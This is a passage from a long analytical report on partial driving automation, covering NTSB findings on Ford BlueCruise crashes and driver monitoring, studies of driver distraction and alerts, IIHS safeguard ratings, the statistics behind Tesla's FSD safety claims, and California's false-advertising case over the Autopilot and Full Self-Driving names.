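|---|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 0 |
| Centre screen | 1.6 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 0 |
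| Centre screen | 1.0 second | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds | 0 |

The timer never got a third of the way to a warning. The driver looked at the road for one second in total, in glances that the NTSB considered too short for him to recognise the stopped Honda. (An earlier passage in the NTSB's report puts his road glances at no more than 0.4 seconds in total, but the glance-by-glance figures add up to one second.)

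Shortening the five-second limit wouldn't necessarily have helped during this period, because the danger came from the pattern of his glances at the screen rather than the length of any one. All three lasted no more than two seconds, the maximum that NHTSA's 2013 guidelines for in-car electronics recommend for a single glance away from the road.

The system warned the driver twice, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. He must have looked up at least briefly each time, since that is how a driver clears the alert, but he went back to the screen. He later told Ford that he didn't recall any alerts and had definitely been paying attention to the road.

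### Would Euro NCAP's rule have warned him?

Euro NCAP asks for more than Ford's system provided. The table uses its October 2025 protocol, which is newer than the cars that crashed:

| Situation | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No warning | Must detect a total of 10 seconds away within 30 seconds |
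| Forward gaze needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds in most cases | 2 seconds |
| Phone in the driver's hand | Not detected | Must detect it in certain positions |

The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It added the four seconds he looked away at the end to the two long glances away that had triggered alerts, each of which lasted at least five or eight seconds. By that estimate he was well over the 10-second limit, and none of his last three glances at the road came close to resetting the count.

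However, the estimate is probably a little high. The first alert came 29 seconds before the crash, so most of the look away that triggered it happened before the 30-second period began. The time inside the period is about 10 to 13 seconds, plus however long he took to look up after each alert, which still reaches the limit.

A bigger uncertainty is whether he watched the road for two full seconds at some point after the first alert, which would have restarted the count. The NTSB's total doesn't settle this, and the answer changes the result:

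- If he never did, the rule would have triggered a warning between 14 and 8 seconds before impact, no later than Ford's own second alert.
- If he did so between the two alerts but not afterwards, a warning might have come in the last few seconds, or not at all.
- If he did so after the second alert, the count would have been at only about five seconds when the car hit the Honda.

So we can't be confident that the cumulative rule would have saved the Honda driver. Euro NCAP's three-second limit would have triggered the second alert at least 10 seconds before impact, giving the Ford driver slightly more time, but he might not have responded any better. The two-second reset is still a clear improvement because it requires the driver to look long enough to notice something.

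The NTSB recommended that Ford's new vehicles warn drivers when short distractions add up, and that the first and later alerts come soon enough to minimise the time a driver spends looking away.

### Mistaking a phone for the road

The Philadelphia crash revealed a different problem. The system recorded the driver as looking towards the windshield throughout the last five seconds before impact. But an image from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, showed her holding a rectangular object in her left hand near the top of the steering wheel.

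NTSB investigators tested whether the camera could distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. They sat a volunteer in another Mach-E in the same position as the driver in the picture and asked him to look at a phone held at the top of the wheel and at markers around the windshield. The system classified his gaze at the phone as "Front Windshield" whether he held it upright or sideways.

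The system nearly always classified his gaze correctly as off the road when he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone there, or at markers just below the windshield. But a phone in this position lies in the same direction as the road. The camera sits on top of the steering column facing the driver, so it couldn't see what was between the wheel and the windshield.

The test used only one volunteer, who was three inches taller than the Philadelphia driver, and it can't prove that the driver was reading a phone. But it does show that the system could miss a driver who is reading one, and a more accurate eye tracker of the same kind might have the same problem. Ford would need a way to recognise the phone itself.

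Euro NCAP tests whether driver-monitoring systems detect phone use. According to the NTSB, the phone positions in the protocol include the parts of the steering wheel from 9 to 11 o'clock and from 1 to 3 o'clock, just below the view through the windshield. A car might therefore pass and still fail to detect a phone held at the very top of the wheel.

### How drivers' habits change

The best available studies filmed volunteers who drove borrowed cars for a month. One of them, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), studied 29 people in the Boston area driving a 2017 Volvo S90. Its partial automation, Pilot Assist, requires the driver to keep steering. The researchers measured how often drivers did something else that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating, or operating the car's controls.

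The volunteers took part in three groups because Volvo's dealer updated the software twice during the project. The percentages below are shares of driving time on highways and similar roads:

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist in weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
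| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

At first, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. Later, they were more than three times as distracted with it as they had been at the start. This fits the idea that people grow complacent as they come to trust a system. But group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the last two weeks, so one or two people eating in the car could have produced much of the increase. Phones and the car's own controls accounted for very little of it.

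Group C provides more data, and its drivers were distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist from the beginning. In the first two weeks, the average spell of using a phone or the car's controls lasted 24 seconds with Pilot Assist and nine seconds without it. The difference in overall distraction between Pilot Assist and manual driving was statistically significant only in those two weeks.

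*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a later abstract of the research, suggests that group C's heavy use on roads that suited the system may explain the early distraction. Group C drove more than twice as much as either of the other groups, and its training emphasised the system's benefits, whereas theirs emphasised its limits. The software may also have contributed, because the first update kept lane centring on in places where it had previously cut out, such as some curves and exits, and drivers may pay less attention to a car that needs less help.

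The groups also differed in how often drivers took their hands off the wheel. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, an account of an earlier analysis of group A, lead author Ian Reagan said that drivers who had got used to lane centring were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Group B's drivers kept a hand on the wheel virtually all the time. Even a real effect found in ten people may not apply to other drivers.

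### Do warnings help?

The most detailed evidence on warnings comes from the Tesla study, in which Mueller and colleagues lent a 2020 Model 3 for a month each to 14 people who had never used partial automation. They recorded 3,858 alerts over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, or about one every three miles. The car first displayed a silent request to apply force to the wheel. If the driver didn't respond, it added sounds, then finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

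| Alerts per 1,000 miles on Autopilot | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First, silent stage only | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated to a later stage | 4.2 | 1.5 |

The drivers learned to avoid the unpleasant escalated alerts, which became 64% less common. This is good evidence that the system changed behaviour, because an escalated alert follows a long lapse. But silent alerts became 26% more common. By the fourth week, drivers took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended than in the first week. They also spent more time around the silent alerts looking off the road and doing things unrelated to driving.

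Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts overall, so the trend mostly reflects that person's behavior. This also shows that a small minority may ignore warnings that work on most people, and a lockout at least stops them from continuing.

The silent alerts appeared on the centre screen, and many drivers looked there instead of at the road. Drivers looked at the road or mirrors 77% of the time just before an alert, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. The alerts got more hands onto the wheel, but they didn't leave drivers watching the road any more than before. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, IIHS president David Harkey comments that if a system trains drivers to think attention means nudging the wheel, they will nudge the wheel.

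The researchers had no comparison group driving without alerts, so they couldn't measure how much worse people would have behaved without them. The cars' software dated from 2021 and 2022, before the Autopilot recall, and didn't use the cabin camera to monitor Autopilot drivers. The volunteers were new to both the car and Autopilot, so their habits after a month may differ from those of people who have owned a Tesla for years. MIT researchers are studying owners over longer periods.

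### Why the system's design matters

In an IIHS survey, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, according to Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022). Different cars attract different buyers, so the systems' design may not explain the whole gap. Still, it is worrying that about half of Super Cruise users felt this way, since that system uses a camera to enforce attention.

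How the car responds to the driver's steering may also affect how attentive the driver stays. BlueCruise and ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver makes a small correction within the lane, while Super Cruise and Autopilot stop centring the car. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners comparing the two approaches. The NTSB cites research suggesting that sharing the steering improves engagement, partly because the driver can feel that the car isn't holding its line perfectly.

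This benefit depends on drivers having their hands on the wheel. BlueCruise allowed shared steering in both fatal crashes, but the San Antonio driver wasn't touching the wheel and the Philadelphia driver appeared to be resting her forearms on it. Carmakers that offer hands-free driving therefore lose much of the benefit of using shared steering to keep drivers involved.

### The safeguard ratings

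Buyers can't easily judge in a showroom how well a system keeps drivers attentive. In March 2024, IIHS began rating the safeguards in partial automation as good, acceptable, marginal or poor, using a test protocol that assesses how well they help drivers use the technology appropriately (IIHS, 2024).

To earn a good rating from IIHS, a system must monitor the driver's gaze and hand position and use several kinds of escalating alerts, among other requirements. IIHS also has rules on the driver's role in automatic lane changes and on what the car does when the driver doesn't respond. Its testers check how accurately the car tracks the eyes and head, whether it detects a driver holding a phone-sized object, and how easily someone could fool the hands-on check.

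The first results were dismal. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) lists no good ratings among 14 systems, and 11 poor ones. PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) names the systems:

| Rating | Systems |
|---|---|
| Good | None |
| Acceptable | Lexus Teammate with Advanced Drive |
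| Marginal | GM Super Cruise; Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link |
| Poor | Ford BlueCruise, Tesla Autopilot, Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta), Genesis Highway Driving Assist 2 and seven others |

These grades date from early 2024, and carmakers have changed their software since. IIHS does not appear to have published a second full round of grades. IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) lists the requirements for the basic Top Safety Pick award, which cover crash tests, headlights and pedestrian crash prevention. A car with poor safeguards for partial automation can therefore still earn that award.

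Consumer Reports began its own ratings in 2023. Automotive Fleet reported that the organization had announced it would give cars points for partial automation only if they monitored drivers adequately, and that it would consider IIHS's safeguard ratings. That gives carmakers a reason to add monitoring.

The two organisations have rated some of the same vehicles differently, which the NTSB attributes to the lack of agreed standards. The NTSB also writes that both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other systems, which is hard to reconcile with the poor grade from IIHS. BlueCruise may have done better on individual criteria than on the overall rating.

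Even a good rating would mean only that a system met a list of design requirements. The ratings would be more convincing if researchers showed that drivers of highly rated cars spend more time watching the road.

### Tesla's change on phone use

Since the month-long study, Tesla has started using the cabin camera to track the driver's eyes, Electrek reports. A driver can lose access to Full Self-Driving (Supervised) after five attention violations, according to EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025).

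Tesla relaxed this monitoring in late 2025. Musk told shareholders in early November that the company would let drivers text "within a month or two", after reviewing its safety statistics. On 4 December, when a Tesla owner asked him whether version 14.2.1 allowed drivers to use their phones for longer, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Fortune, 2025).

Texting while driving can be illegal even when Tesla's software allows it. EVXL counts 49 states that ban it, all but Montana, and notes that the driver remains liable. About half the states also ban all handheld phone use at the wheel, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Full Self-Driving, Now With More Texting And Driving*. In Sylhet Mirror's *Is texting behind the wheel of a self-driving Tesla crazy?*, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objects that Tesla is allowing its customers to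 break the law.

Tesla could argue that strict monitoring backfires if drivers switch the system off so they can text while steering by hand. That is plausible, and mileage and camera data could test it. But Tesla would need to show that this effect outweighs the extra texting that looser monitoring permits. IIHS's *Distracted driving* reports that studies of everyday driving have consistently linked handling a phone to a higher crash risk.

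Surrounding traffic is also a doubtful guide to when drivers can safely look away. A witness to the San Antonio crash described the traffic as sparse, and the road was straight, dry and lit. A system that relaxed its monitoring in light traffic might have monitored the driver least closely as the Ford approached the stopped Honda.

NHTSA does not appear to have announced any action specifically over the change. It had sent Tesla its long list of questions about traffic violations on 3 December, the day before Musk's reply. If the agency pursues the matter, Tesla will find it hard to call texting an unforeseeable misuse, because its chief executive has publicly said the software allows it.

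## Do these systems make driving safer, as makers claim?

Tesla advertises that drivers using FSD have eight or nine times fewer serious crashes per mile than the average American. Most of that gap comes from the choice of comparison. The crash rate with FSD is about half that of Teslas driven by hand on similar roads. That would still be a large benefit if the software caused it, but it is impossible to tell from Tesla's data because drivers choose when to switch the system on.

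### What Tesla claims

In 2026, Tesla's safety page listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, Electrek reports. The FSD figure comes from 830 major collisions over roughly 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. By November, Tesla's claim had grown to nine times fewer major collisions, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* by the critical blogger Motorhead (2026).

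Tesla's latest crash figures for Autopilot appear to be from the third quarter of 2025. Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* reports one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 993,000 miles without it, a ratio of about 6.4. InsideEVs' *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* puts the claimed advantage at nine times, down from ten earlier in the year. The nine-times figure probably uses a different comparison group.

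Tesla calls a collision "major" if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. A "minor" collision changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds without setting off a restraint. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it.

Ford would struggle to calculate an equivalent figure for BlueCruise from its telematics, which the NTSB found did not transmit airbag deployments.

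### The average American driver

Tesla says it calculated its "U.S. average" from two federal sources, dividing the miles that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. A car with a dented bumper counts towards the average if the other car was towed, while a Tesla counts only if its own restraints deployed.

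The federal data also record airbag deployments, so Tesla could have compared the same kind of crash. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, did this for Reuters (2026). His comparison reduced the tenfold advantage Tesla was then claiming for Autopilot and FSD together to about threefold. The same correction would raise the current average from 660,000 miles per crash to about 2 million, and cut FSD's eightfold advantage to less than threefold.

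This correction may make Tesla look slightly worse than it should. Tesla's cars report their own crashes, whereas the federal figures leave out crashes that nobody reported to the police. The corrected figure for the average car is also suspiciously close to Tesla's figure for manually driven Teslas with modern safety features, which go about 2 million miles between major collisions. It would be odd if these Teslas were no safer than the average car, which is much older.

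The headline ratio also doesn't adjust for vehicle age. According to Reuters, the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8. Newer cars of most brands have automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings, so they should crash less than older cars. Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla acknowledges the age of the average car in its own account of the method.

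Tesla's customers also tend to be older than other drivers. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) uses a 2018 survey of 424 Tesla owners, of whom only 0.7% were aged 16 to 24, compared with 12% of licensed drivers. In a large study of ordinary driving, drivers aged 16 to 24 had 1,413 fairly serious crashes per 100 million miles, more than twice the rate of drivers aged 55 to 74. Goodall estimates that Tesla customers' crash rate would have been about 11% higher if they had been as young as the general public.

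Tesla goes well beyond the ratio when it says that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year. That figure assumes FSD-equipped Teslas replace every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles.

### How road type changed the Autopilot figures

Drivers mostly used Autopilot on highways, where cars crash less often per mile because there are few junctions, pedestrians or parked cars. Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, examined how much this made Autopilot look safer in Tesla's quarterly figures from July 2018 to March 2021.

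Tesla hadn't published how much Autopilot driving takes place on fast roads or how crash rates differ by road type, so both numbers come from other studies. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of manual miles. A study of ordinary driving that followed 3,500 people between 2012 and 2014 found that drivers crashed about 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them.

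The calculation for the first quarter of 2021 works like this:

1. Tesla's figures amount to 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot on.
2. Call the freeway crash rate *f*. The rate on other roads is then 2.01*f*, and the overall rate is 0.93*f* + 0.07 × 2.01*f* = 23.9.
3. Solving this gives about 22.3 crashes on freeways and 44.9 on other roads.
4. Ordinary drivers do 28% of their miles on freeways and 72% elsewhere. With that mix, Autopilot's rate would be 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9, or about 38.6.

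Goodall made the same adjustment for Teslas driven by hand with their safety features on. The figure for these cars hardly changed, because their mix of roads was already close to the national mix.

| First quarter of 2021 | Autopilot, crashes per 100 million miles | Driven by hand, crashes per 100 million miles | Autopilot's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Tesla reported it | 23.9 | 48.8 | 51% |
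| Adjusted for road type | 38.6 | 49.5 | 22% |

Averaged over all eleven quarters, Autopilot's advantage fell from 43% to 10% after the adjustment. In two quarters of 2019, its adjusted crash rate was higher than that of Teslas driven by hand.

Even the 10% figure is uncertain, because it depends heavily on the 2.01 ratio of crash rates off and on highways. Data Tesla has since published imply a higher ratio for its own cars. In 2025, Teslas driven by hand had about 3.5 times as many major collisions per mile off highways as on them. With 3.5 in place of 2.01, Autopilot's 22% advantage in early 2021 becomes a disadvantage of about 15%. The published figures never showed a clear benefit, but this calculation doesn't establish that Autopilot made driving more dangerous either. The 3.5 ratio comes from later cars, and the shares of driving on each type of road come from a handful of vehicles,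 many of them around Boston.

The same problem would affect crash rates for other highway systems. Goodall cites a study in which 99% of Super Cruise miles were on freeways, so a fair comparison would use only freeway driving. Researchers at the driverless-taxi company Waymo (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) have built benchmarks with separate crash rates for freeways and surface streets, using police-reported crashes and mileage from four states.

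### What Tesla has corrected

In November 2025, Tesla removed Autopilot from its FSD statistics, which took out many easy highway miles. It also began reporting highway and non-highway driving separately. The federal data have no matching split, so Tesla estimated one by assuming that crash risk for the average car is divided between the two kinds of road in the same way as for Teslas driven by hand. The separate "U.S. averages" therefore add no independent evidence about ordinary cars.

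Tesla kept the mismatch between airbag and tow-truck crashes, the older comparison cars and the five-second rule in its headline comparison. It argues that these limitations matter little because the comparison with its own manually driven cars is more direct and leads to the same conclusion. That second comparison does deserve more attention than the headline one.

### Comparing Teslas with other Teslas

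Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence supporting its application for European approval, gives crash counts and mileage for North America from January to October 2025. Tesla says it spent several months checking the data with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. Both groups in this table have automatic emergency braking and other active safety features:

| Type of road | Major collisions per million miles, driven by hand | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Difference |
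|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.213 | 0.118 | 45% lower |
| Arterial (main through road) | 0.459 | 0.144 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector (busy local road) | 0.760 | 0.383 | 50% lower |
| Local access (such as a residential street) | 0.999 | 0.597 | 40% lower |

Chance is unlikely to explain these differences. Even on local streets, where FSD had only 49 major collisions, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 21% to 55%.

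Across all roads, FSD's crash rate is 61% lower than the rate for manual driving, but this comparison has the same flaw as the old Autopilot figures, because 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. Multiplying the manual crash rate on each type of road by FSD's mileage there corrects for the different mix of roads. At those rates, manual drivers would have had about 753 major collisions over FSD's 1.9 billion miles. FSD users had 382, or 49% fewer.

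The results for 2026 may be less favourable. Motorhead counts 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments in NHTSA's data for January to September, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, and argues that crashes have grown faster than miles. Part of any rise in the crash rate would come from more non-highway driving, which the same post puts at 42% of FSD miles, up from 36%. At 2025 crash rates, that shift alone would raise the overall rate by about 7%. A worsening trend also wouldn't show that FSD is less safe than human drivers, which is the claim in the post's title.

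### How much of the benefit comes from emergency braking?

Tesla's data include a third group, mainly early Model S and Model X cars without active safety features. Applying each group's crash rates to the same 1.9 billion miles gives a rough idea of what each step might contribute:

| Group | Major collisions over FSD's 2025 miles |
|---|---|
| Driven by hand, no active safety features | About 1,851 (estimated) |
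| Driven by hand, with active safety features | About 753 (estimated) |
| FSD | 382 (actual) |

About three-quarters of the total drop occurs without FSD switched on. A maker that compares a new car using partial automation with an old car driven by hand therefore credits the automation with much of the improvement that the rest of the car provides.

The first step measures more than emergency braking, because the older Teslas also lack several other features, such as blind-spot monitoring and lane-departure correction. Their age and owners may also differ in ways that affect crashes, and that group had only 189 major collisions. Still, drivers steer for themselves while they get the benefit of emergency braking, so it doesn't create the problem of keeping them attentive.

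The second step concerns FSD, so it is weak evidence about more basic Level 2 systems. Goodall's adjusted figures are for Autopilot, which is closer to those systems, and they are consistent with a small benefit, no benefit, or some harm.

### Why the 49% may be too generous

Drivers decide when to use FSD. If they take over in heavy rain, at a confusing junction or whenever the car makes them nervous, Tesla's comparison counts those harder miles as manual driving. Tesla concedes that the comparison does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was, and that the results are not "causal estimates from a randomized experiment".

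Tesla's lane-change figures suggest that the circumstances in which people drive by hand affect the comparison. On highways, Tesla recorded eight minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million by hand, a 99% lower rate with FSD. Better software could explain some of that difference, but FSD's advantage in minor highway collisions overall is only 52%. One likely reason for the gap is that manual lane changes include swerves to avoid a crash, when a collision is already likely.

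The cars may differ as well. Tesla limited the FSD group to vehicles with Hardware 4, a recent version of its onboard computer, but does not appear to have limited the manual group this way. People who pay for FSD may also drive differently from those who don't.

The five-second rule has attracted more criticism. If FSD steers towards danger and the driver takes over six seconds before impact, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds, and Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the agency whether it had examined the difference (Senator Markey's office, 2026). But the rule is unlikely to explain FSD's whole advantage. For that, drivers would have to have taken over more than five seconds before impact in about 370 additional major collisions, nearly as many as Tesla counted for FSD. Most of the crashes in NHTSA's first Autopilot investigation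 developed in less than five seconds.

Missing crashes are harder to assess. The senators note that Tesla may receive no data when a car has no mobile signal or the impact destroys its communications equipment. These gaps should affect both groups of Teslas about equally, so they matter more for the comparison with the national average.

Airbag deployment is also a poor measure of harm to people outside the car. A 2,000 kg car that hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 40 mph loses only about 1.5 mph in the collision, well below Tesla's 5 mph threshold for a minor collision. If the pedestrian dies and no restraint deploys, the death could be missing from both of Tesla's categories.

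### Why a more reliable system can be less safe

Tesla's crash rates cover the software and a supervising driver together. Ten traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that this makes the comparison with human drivers flawed, since a human is driving in both cases. This is a strong objection to any claim that the software drives better than a person. But the combined rate is still the relevant one for someone deciding whether to use FSD, because it is sold as a system that a driver must supervise.

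The two parts can move in opposite directions. As the software improves, drivers have fewer mistakes to correct and may grow complacent. These invented figures show what can happen:

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistakes by the software | One per 1,000 miles | One per 10,000 miles |
| Mistakes the driver fails to correct | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Resulting crashes | One per 1 million miles | One per 500,000 miles |

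The later software is ten times more reliable, but its users crash twice as often.

So far, Tesla's data don't show this happening with FSD on city streets. The rate of major collisions on urban collectors fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, while Tesla says drivers were disengaging the system less often. The rate also fell on arterials and local streets and rose by 17% on highways, but these changes could be due to chance. The highway rate is worth watching because drivers can go longest there without having to intervene.

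A good average can also hide a specific defect. If FSD prevented 100 crashes caused by tired drivers but caused 20 by running red lights, its users would be safer overall, but it would still harm people at junctions, and NHTSA could still ask Tesla to fix the problem. Former Tesla employees who labelled video for training told Reuters that they regularly saw FSD fail to pull over for emergency vehicles or to leave motorcyclists enough space. Their accounts suggest which failures to investigate but not how common they are, because the employees saw only the clips Tesla assigned to them.

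### What data would settle the question

In their letter, the senators asked NHTSA to require makers to report mileage, the number of vehicles, crash severity, road type and operating conditions, along with the data and methods behind any public safety claim. Outsiders could then repeat the adjustments above for every maker and also adjust for weather and time of day. They still couldn't fully account for drivers switching the system off when driving gets difficult.

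A randomised trial could show whether these systems make driving safer. Tesla has already given some owners trial periods of FSD. It could choose at random which cars get one, then compare all the crashes in each group, whether or not FSD was on at the time. Counting every crash would remove the arguments over takeovers, and choosing the cars at random would remove those over who chooses to use the system.

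Such a trial would have to be large. If owners used FSD for 30% of their miles and it halved their crash rate during those miles, their overall rate would fall by 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, Tesla would need about 1.3 billion miles of driving in each group. Its engineers drove 793,000 test miles in Europe with no collisions that Tesla attributed to FSD, but that is far too few miles to show whether FSD reduces crashes. At the North American rate, people driving Teslas by hand would average fewer than one major collision over that distance.

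About 500,000 cars in each group would be enough for a three-month trial, and Tesla has enough cars to run one. It counts more than three million in the United States, which together cover over 30 billion miles a year.

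## Who acts when a name or advertisement overstates what a system can do?

Most of the pressure on Tesla over its product names has come from California and from private lawsuits. NHTSA has no general power over advertising, so it can't ban a misleading name, though it can use one as evidence in a defect case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against deceptive business practices, could act nationally, but it does not appear to have brought a case over any of these systems.

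| Who can act | What they have to show | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A safety defect, with the name as supporting evidence | A recall |
| FTC | A deceptive business practice | An order to stop |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Untrue or misleading advertising by a company it licenses | Suspension or loss of the licence |
| Buyers | That the company misled them and they lost money | Compensation |
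| Crash victims | That a defect or poor warning helped cause the crash | Compensation, and sometimes punitive damages |

### What NHTSA can do with a name

When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in 2024, it wrote that the name "Autopilot" suggests "drivers not being in control". It said competitors use more cautious words, such as "assist", "sense" and "team", which imply that the driver and the car work together.

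This criticism matters legally because manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable misuse. If a product's name suggests that the driver can relax, the company will struggle to argue that it could not have expected drivers to do so. In its poor-visibility investigation, NHTSA seems to be using Musk's public statements about Full Self-Driving in the same way.

Tesla's 2023 recall changed Autopilot's alerts and controls but not its name, and the company kept selling new cars with "Autopilot" for another two years despite the criticism.

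Two consumer groups, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog, had gone to other agencies long before. Their *Request for Investigation of Illegal, Misleading and Dangerous Statements in Marketing* (2018) asked the California DMV to look into how Tesla sold Autopilot. Their *Letter to FTC on Tesla Deceptive Practices* (2019) argued that Tesla had made it reasonable for owners to believe that their cars could drive themselves. California opened an investigation in 2021.

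### Do names change what people believe?

IIHS published the best-known survey on this question in 2019. It gave more than 2,000 drivers the names of five Level 2 systems, without saying who made them or what they did. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. The share was no higher than 33% for any other name, including Super Cruise, the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving.

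The survey shows that people form different expectations from names alone, though "Autopilot" was already famous and some respondents had probably seen videos of Teslas. It is weaker evidence about owners, who also learn from driving the car. In the later IIHS survey of users, Super Cruise drivers, rather than Autopilot drivers, were the most comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. After a few months of driving, the name may matter less than how well the system seems to work.

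A poll that Tesla itself commissioned for the California case found that the names had at least partly confused roughly a third of buyers about what the systems could do, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. A third is a lot of people for a product that depends on the driver's supervision, though Tesla could fairly reply that most buyers understood. None of this research measures whether a more modest name would prevent crashes.

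### The California case

The DMV could act because Tesla needs its licences to build and sell cars in the state. In July 2022 it formally accused the company of advertising that was untrue or misleading. The California DMV's *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Tesla Inc* (2022) objects to four things on Tesla's website:

- the name "Autopilot";
- the name "Full Self-Driving Capability";
- a claim that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat";
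- a description of a journey in which the owner gets in, the car works out the destination from their calendar, drives there and parks itself.

Tesla's website also carried a disclaimer, which stated that the current features needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The DMV argued that this contradicted the claims without curing them. (The department's later press releases date its accusations to November 2023. It probably filed an amended version then, since Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* gives the case title as "First Amended Accusation".)

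Tesla argued that the DMV was violating its right to free speech, and that the department had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016 without objecting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). It also called the term "self-driving" "aspirational", WardsAuto reports.

The free-speech argument depends on the names not being misleading, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial advertising. The complaint about delay is stronger, since a company that builds a brand for years while its regulator stays silent has some reason to feel ambushed. But the regulator's silence didn't make the names more accurate, and drivers who bought the cars in the meantime didn't know about it.

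In June 2024, an administrative law judge, who hears disputes between state agencies and the companies they regulate, refused to dismiss the case, without ruling on its merits (Claims Journal, *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV*, 2024). A five-day hearing followed in July 2025, and the judge sent the DMV a proposed decision on 20 November.

According to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, the judge found that the name "Autopilot" was ambiguous and that Tesla had used the ambiguity to mislead. A reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot didn't need their constant attention, the judge found, though Tesla had long maintained that the word refers to aircraft systems that still need a pilot. The judge found "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take that name literally. Tesla also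 said the "no action required" sentence was about the future, but the judge pointed out that Tesla had written it in the present tense.

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each, but rejected restitution because the case hadn't established how much anyone had lost. On 16 December 2025 the California DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty. According to the department's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), it permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect. Because of the stay, Tesla's California factory was not at serious risk after that date.

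Tesla discontinued Autopilot in January 2026. On 17 February, the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced that Tesla had stopped using the term "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. The department also accepted the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which Tesla had adopted earlier.

The DMV's acceptance of the name is hard to reconcile with the original accusation. The name still contains the three words that the judge called false, followed by one that contradicts them. But a qualification in the name is much harder to miss than a disclaimer further down a web page, and the DMV may have decided that this was the most it could get without a longer dispute.

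In a complaint dated 13 February, Tesla asked the Superior Court of California to overturn the DMV's false advertising ruling, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. Tesla argues that the DMV "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser and never proved that consumers were confused. The company has already changed its marketing, so it wants the finding itself removed, perhaps because people suing Tesla can cite it. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

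### Why buyers have found it harder to sue

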